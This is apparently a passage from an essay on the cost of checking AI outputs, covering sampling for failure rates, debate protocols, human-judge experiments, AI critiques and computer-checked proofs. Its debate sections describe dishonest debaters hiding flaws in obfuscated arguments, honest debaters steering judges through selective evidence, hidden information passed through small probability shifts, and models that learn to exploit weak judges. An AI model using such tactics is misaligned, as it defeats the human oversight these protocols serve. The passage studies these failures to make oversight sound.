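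The equations leave out sampling, which is their most important omission for estimating failure rates. They compare the cost of one check with the budget for one task, as if someone had to verify every output. Suppose a check costs $270 and a firm can afford only $10 of checking per task. Under the equations, this task is too expensive to verify. But if the firm runs 100,000 such tasks, it can check 2,995 of them for about $8 per task, and if it finds no failures, it can be confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Sampling doesn't help a firm that has to catch every failure, as with Knuth's new errors. Such a firm does face the limit that Catalini and colleagues describe. If a check takes a tenth of the task time, one full-time reviewer can keep up with AI agents doing the work of at most ten people.

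Waiting for outcomes is harder to get around than the cost of expert time. The cost model counts the expert's wage for the whole of t, the time until the outcome is known, because the expert remains answerable until then. That time ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Counting all of it overstates the cost of a sample, since 299 investments can mature at the same time while the expert does other work. But spending more can't shorten the wait, and results that take five years to arrive will be about an AI model that nobody uses any more.

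The paper has had a mixed reception. The magazine Farsight praised its clarity about the problems of using AI at scale, while joking that it fails to deliver the simplicity in its title. In *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) called it fun and full of ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop", with economic theory that seemed to be there for show. Clark also suspected that AI had written parts of it. (The paper thanks four AI models for their help.)

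The blog post *Theory Slop*, which was drafted with the help of AI, adopts that phrase and adds more specific objections. One is that if AI gets as good as the paper predicts, it won't need people to check its work. I don't find that in the paper's equations. The paper's uncertainty is about whether AI will do what people want, and a very able system can still pursue the wrong goal.

 

The post also argues that unverified work is not worth the risk for lawyers, doctors and engineers, who sign off their work under licence and can lose their careers over it. That is a fair point, but more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations suggest that the threat doesn't always work. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini himself advises policymakers to invest in tools that monitor AI outputs and to bring people back in when needed.

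### Work that is easier to check than to do

One reason for optimism is that many answers are much easier to check than to find. One example is a problem of Knuth's, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*. It involved a three-dimensional grid with m³ points and 3m³ one-way connections. Knuth wanted to divide the connections into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once, for every m greater than two.

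Claude found a method after Knuth had been stuck for weeks. For any particular m, a short program can check the result by following the three trips and confirming that they visit every point and use every connection once. For m = 10, a computer can follow all 3,000 moves in a fraction of a second. Showing that the method works for every m is harder and requires a proof.

Bug reports are similarly easy to check. Finding the bug in Knuth's old program took about 25 years, but once someone has a case in which a program fails, anyone can run it and see. Showing that a program has no bugs left is much harder, and a reviewer who marks an output as sound is doing something closer to that. The time needed to confirm a failure can therefore be a poor guide to the time needed to confirm that an output is sound.

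AI tools can also save time on clean checks, even if they make reviewers less thorough. Suppose a tool that summarises the work cuts a check from 2.7 hours to about half an hour, but lowers sensitivity from 80% to 40%. The team needs twice as many clean checks to reach the same bound, but each takes a fifth of the time, so the total time falls by 60%. This works only if the team has measured the new sensitivity. If it assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of failures, its bound will be half as high as it should be.

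Such tools help least when the reviewer has to redo the work to judge it, for example to check whether a legal analysis left out a precedent. For this kind of work, the bottom row of the projection is the realistic one.

### Does the cost explode with the number of steps?

A 27-hour task can involve hundreds of steps, and in some worst-case calculations the amount of checking needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Verification Tax* gives a factor of 1,024 for ten steps, although its calculation concerns calibration. If each step can go two ways, a ten-step task can unfold in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and a 20-step task in about a million.

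A reviewer of finished work reads only the path the model took. If each step takes six minutes to check, ten steps take an hour and 100 steps take ten hours. Checking time grows exponentially only if someone wants a guarantee for every possible path, which isn't needed to bound the failure rate.

A more realistic danger is that checking time grows with the square of the number of steps. If the reviewer has to compare every step with every other, ten steps require 45 comparisons and 100 steps require 4,950. Tasks ten times as long would then take about 100 times as long to check, and the $810,000 sample would cost about $82 million after one year instead of two. In well-organised work, each part depends on only a few others, so most of these comparisons are unnecessary. A developer can reduce the cost of checking by having its agents divide their work into separate parts with clear boundaries.

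Checking single steps instead of whole tasks doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The task's failure rate will be below 1% if the average step fails less than 0.01% of the time, whether or not the failures are related. Showing that requires checking 29,956 randomly chosen steps and finding no errors. If a whole task takes 2.7 hours to check and each step takes a hundredth of that, checking the steps takes 809 hours, compared with 807 hours for checking 299 whole tasks.

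Checking scattered steps would take much longer in practice, because the reviewer has to understand what came before each one. If that takes ten minutes per step, the total rises to about 5,800 hours, seven times as long as checking whole tasks. Some failures also don't belong to any single step, such as when the agent never gets round to a requirement.

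## Can a few human judgements settle a large question?

A reviewer who checks random steps of a long task mostly reads correct ones, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second AI model point out the errors. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person judges which is right. Developers would train both models to win, which rewards exposing the other side's mistakes. The argument should then narrow to a point small enough for the person to judge.

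### One disputed step in a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge would have to read to reach the right verdict, even if one side is dishonest.

Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question comes from a computation with a million small steps, each of which combines two earlier values by a simple rule. One model, the defender, argues that the answer is no. The other, the challenger, argues that it is yes. They settle the matter by *cross-examination*:

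1. The defender writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge looks up that step and reads three values, the result and its two inputs.
4. If the result breaks the rule, the challenger wins. Otherwise the defender wins.

If the defender's final "no" is wrong, at least one step must have a wrong result. The first such step has correct inputs, so its result can't follow from them, and the challenger wins by naming that step. If the defender has made no mistakes, any step the challenger names will pass.

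The judge needs 20 bits to identify one step among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and three more for the values. That makes 23. For a computation of s steps,

bits read = log₂(s) + 3

so a billion steps would take 33. Only the last three bits need any judging. If a step took a person ten minutes to judge, the whole computation would take more than 90 years of full-time work and cost about $17 million. The disputed step would cost $17.

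When a computation is far too long to write down, the defender can state what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and the challenger picks the half with the mistake. After 100 rounds, a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is narrowed to a single step. Computer scientists already knew that efficient debate can decide any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took.

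Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove, as their main theorem, that for all these questions the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. The defender writes out the steps a judge would take to reach a verdict, and the challenger disputes one of them. The number of bits can be reduced only a little further, because the judge needs at least 20 bits if the answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit question.

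### What the proof assumes

The challenger has to find the mistake, and the theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest defender may be able to write an argument so tangled that no challenger can find the flaw (the *obfuscated arguments problem*). The judge then sees no valid objection and reaches the wrong verdict.

The judge also has to be right about every small step. Suppose a human judge wrongly rejects one sound step in 10,000, and the challenger can predict which ones. A correct computation of a million steps then contains about 100 steps on which a dishonest challenger would win. That error rate would be excellent for checking a random sample, but in a debate an opponent chooses the step, so even very rare mistakes can decide the outcome.

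Finally, the question has to break into steps that a person can judge separately. A computation is already made of such steps. For a legal analysis, the two models and the judge would first have to agree on how the conclusion follows from smaller claims. Debate has one advantage here, which is that a challenger can name a precedent the draft leaves out and the judge can look it up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few human judgements as the theory predicts.

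### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), restricts what the defender may argue, rather than requiring the challenger to find the mistake.

In one example, a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender lists 66 as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. A challenger who checks one entry at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the defender had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and a random check would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. When an argument is this fragile, the challenger may object on those grounds, and the defender then loses.

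The same method can work through several levels of evidence. Suppose each paper rests on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. In one run of the debate, the challenger picks a claim at each level, and a person judges the last one. If the conclusion is false and the challenger has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of the three levels, a run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the error. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it. At ten minutes a judgement and $100 an hour, those runs would cost about $3,200, compared with $16 million for judging every claim at the bottom.

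That is still far more than a single judgement, and Li and colleagues prove that their method is close to the best possible. A protocol that relies only on human judgements, with no information about how people reach them, needs about 58 to be right 95% of the time in this example. The 58 include any judgements that the challenger uses while looking for the mistake. A challenger that could predict people's verdicts accurately could do much of that search without human judgements.

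The protocol also makes honesty each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. An earlier protocol for the same kind of problem guaranteed honest answers only on average over many questions.

But the restriction excludes many problems, such as the million-step computation or a dose calculation, where one wrong step can overturn the answer. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, such as those of a literature review.

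### A correct verdict may not be enough

Even an honest debater can choose which true claims to present, and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a model can use this freedom to pursue another aim without losing the debate. For example, a model defending a correct answer about a drug could present only evidence that makes the manufacturer look good.

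An earlier debate protocol allows for human judgements that vary. The defender states a probability for each step, and the judge accepts small errors in it. By shifting its probabilities slightly in one direction, the defender can pass on information about something the judge never asked about. The shift in any one round is too small to matter, but the information can build up in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding a check for persistent shifts limits this method but gives the judge more work.

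A bound on how often verdicts are wrong therefore doesn't cover what else the judge comes to believe. A team that cares about those other beliefs has to include them in its definition of failure.

The protocol can also require a very large number of human judgements to settle one disputed step when people's judgements vary. In the simplest setting, where a one-point error in the judgements shifts the final probability by at most one point, the defender's stated probability is allowed an error of only about 0.17 percentage points. The formula for settling a dispute then gives roughly 20 million human judgements. The proof uses generous constants, but even the ordinary sample-size formula gives about 350,000 for a margin that narrow when opinion is evenly divided. The number needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

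### Experiments with human judges

The largest recent test used much simpler questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and divided them among five experiments. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

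Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer, which could be true or false, while the person asked it questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. That gives a 95% interval for the final accuracy of about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, possibly through bad luck, so some of the gain may be a return to chance accuracy. After the exchange, the debate group was nine points more accurate than the comparison group, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

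A larger pool gives more confidence that debate helps. It also includes people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, and 61.3% of all its judgements were correct. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Combining separate votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

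The results for AI judges are more mixed than the title suggests. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them beforehand what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
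| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger AI judges had probably learned many of the facts already, and they were still far more accurate than the people. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a true or false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve.

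An accuracy of 57.6% is much too low for measuring a failure rate. A checker with that accuracy on both failures and sound outputs would miss 42.4% of failures and wrongly flag 42.4% of sound outputs. If about half of the outputs are failures, correcting for these errors makes the estimate's variance 43 times as large, so estimating the failure rate to within five percentage points would take about 17,000 checks instead of 385. Experts judging debates in their own field would presumably do better, but this experiment deliberately used people without that knowledge.

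Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues review studies in which short debates failed to help people answer questions about long texts. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to mark answers for training, as evidence that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another study they cite, training models to win debates judged by a weaker AI improved accuracy in maths, but the models learned to exploit the judge.

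*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together, rather than as opponents, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This removes the incentive to win by persuasion, although two cooperating models could agree on a mistake.

### Critiques that help people find errors

In a simpler arrangement, one model lists suspected errors and a person checks them. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed most of the errors that an AI checker flagged in research papers.

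Critiques can reduce the number of checks needed by raising reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch a third of failures unaided and two thirds with a critique, the number of clean checks needed for a 1% limit falls from 898 to 448. At ten minutes per check, the cost falls from $15,000 to about $7,500. Even a perfect critique couldn't reduce the number of checks below 299.

A critique can also influence people's judgement of everything else in the output. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean the critique was informative, or that all four anchored on it. If they anchored, their agreement is weak evidence that the critique was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises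 the related concern that people who use AI to check a claim may look for support for what they already believe.

AI critics can also flag more possible errors than people can check. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. At an hour each and $100 an hour, checking them all would cost $2.3 million. As with Knuth's error reports, a random sample would show roughly what share are real, but people would still have to identify the real ones before fixing them.

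### Proof instead of a sample

When people can state a property exactly, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it then doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker, a small and verified program, rejects it and the model has to try again.

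Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. At ten seconds a line, a person would take about 36,000 hours to read it, at a cost of $3.6 million. Because a computer has checked the proof, people can check just the statement of the theorem, which fits in a sentence. They need to confirm that the formal version of that sentence, including the definitions it uses, means what Fermat meant.

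The same approach now works for some ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

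No amount of sampling could show this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Three million random inputs without a crash would put the crash rate below one in a million, but only for inputs drawn the same way, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The proof covers any input an attacker might choose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and that in some cases it had to fix them before it could prove anything.

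The proofs don't show that the libraries are correct, because the theorem would still be true if a library returned the wrong result without crashing. They cover only the code that the test programs run, one thread at a time. They also use a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, but most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete run of such a program on x86 and Linux.

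When proofs become easier to produce, people still have to get the statements right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the company's own attempt, in which the main human bottleneck was producing the definitions and theorem statements. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could easily read and check them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report the same shift towards specification and modelling in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, but their examples support the claim.

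*who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The central theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, is easy to read and clearly desirable, but it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system whose core components two companies had set out to verify. The companies had proved strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

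People may not have to check every statement. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates code between two proof languages and automatically generates the theorem each translation must satisfy. If people check the generator carefully, they can reuse that judgement for every program it handles. This works well for translation because the original program already defines a correct result. It is much harder to see what would define one for medical advice.

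### Combining these methods with sampling

A debate settles one question about one output. To bound a failure rate, a team still has to draw outputs at random and settle the question for each one. To set the limit at 0.1%, the team needs 2,995 checks that find no failures, whether the person checking reads the whole output or judges one disputed step.

Debate can make each check take much less human time, but this helps only if it doesn't miss too many failures. A debate catches a failure only if the challenger finds the flaw and the judge then agrees. If the challenger finds 80% of flaws and the judge accepts 90% of valid objections, the sensitivity is 72%. The table compares debates that take ten minutes to judge with full checks that take 2.7 hours, leaving out the cost of running the models.

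| Type of check | Failures caught | Clean checks for a 0.1% limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 100% | 2,995 | $810,000 |
| Debate | 100% | 2,995 | $50,000 |
| Debate | 72% | 4,160 | $69,000 |
| Debate | 20% | 14,978 | $250,000 |

Even a poor debate would take less work than full checks here, but a team can use these numbers only if it knows the debate's sensitivity. The team can measure this by planting failures, as with human checkers. The defender should try to hide the planted failures, because a debate that exposes careless mistakes may not expose deliberate ones.

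A formal proof can reduce the number of checks as well, because nobody has to sample the outputs it covers. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs and proves that 9,000 of them never crash. To show that fewer than 0.1% of all 10,000 can crash, the team has to show that fewer than 1% of the other 1,000 can. That takes at most 299 clean checks instead of 2,995, and about $81,000 instead of $810,000. To find out how often the programs do something their users didn't ask for, the team still has to sample from all 10,000, because the proof covers only crashes.
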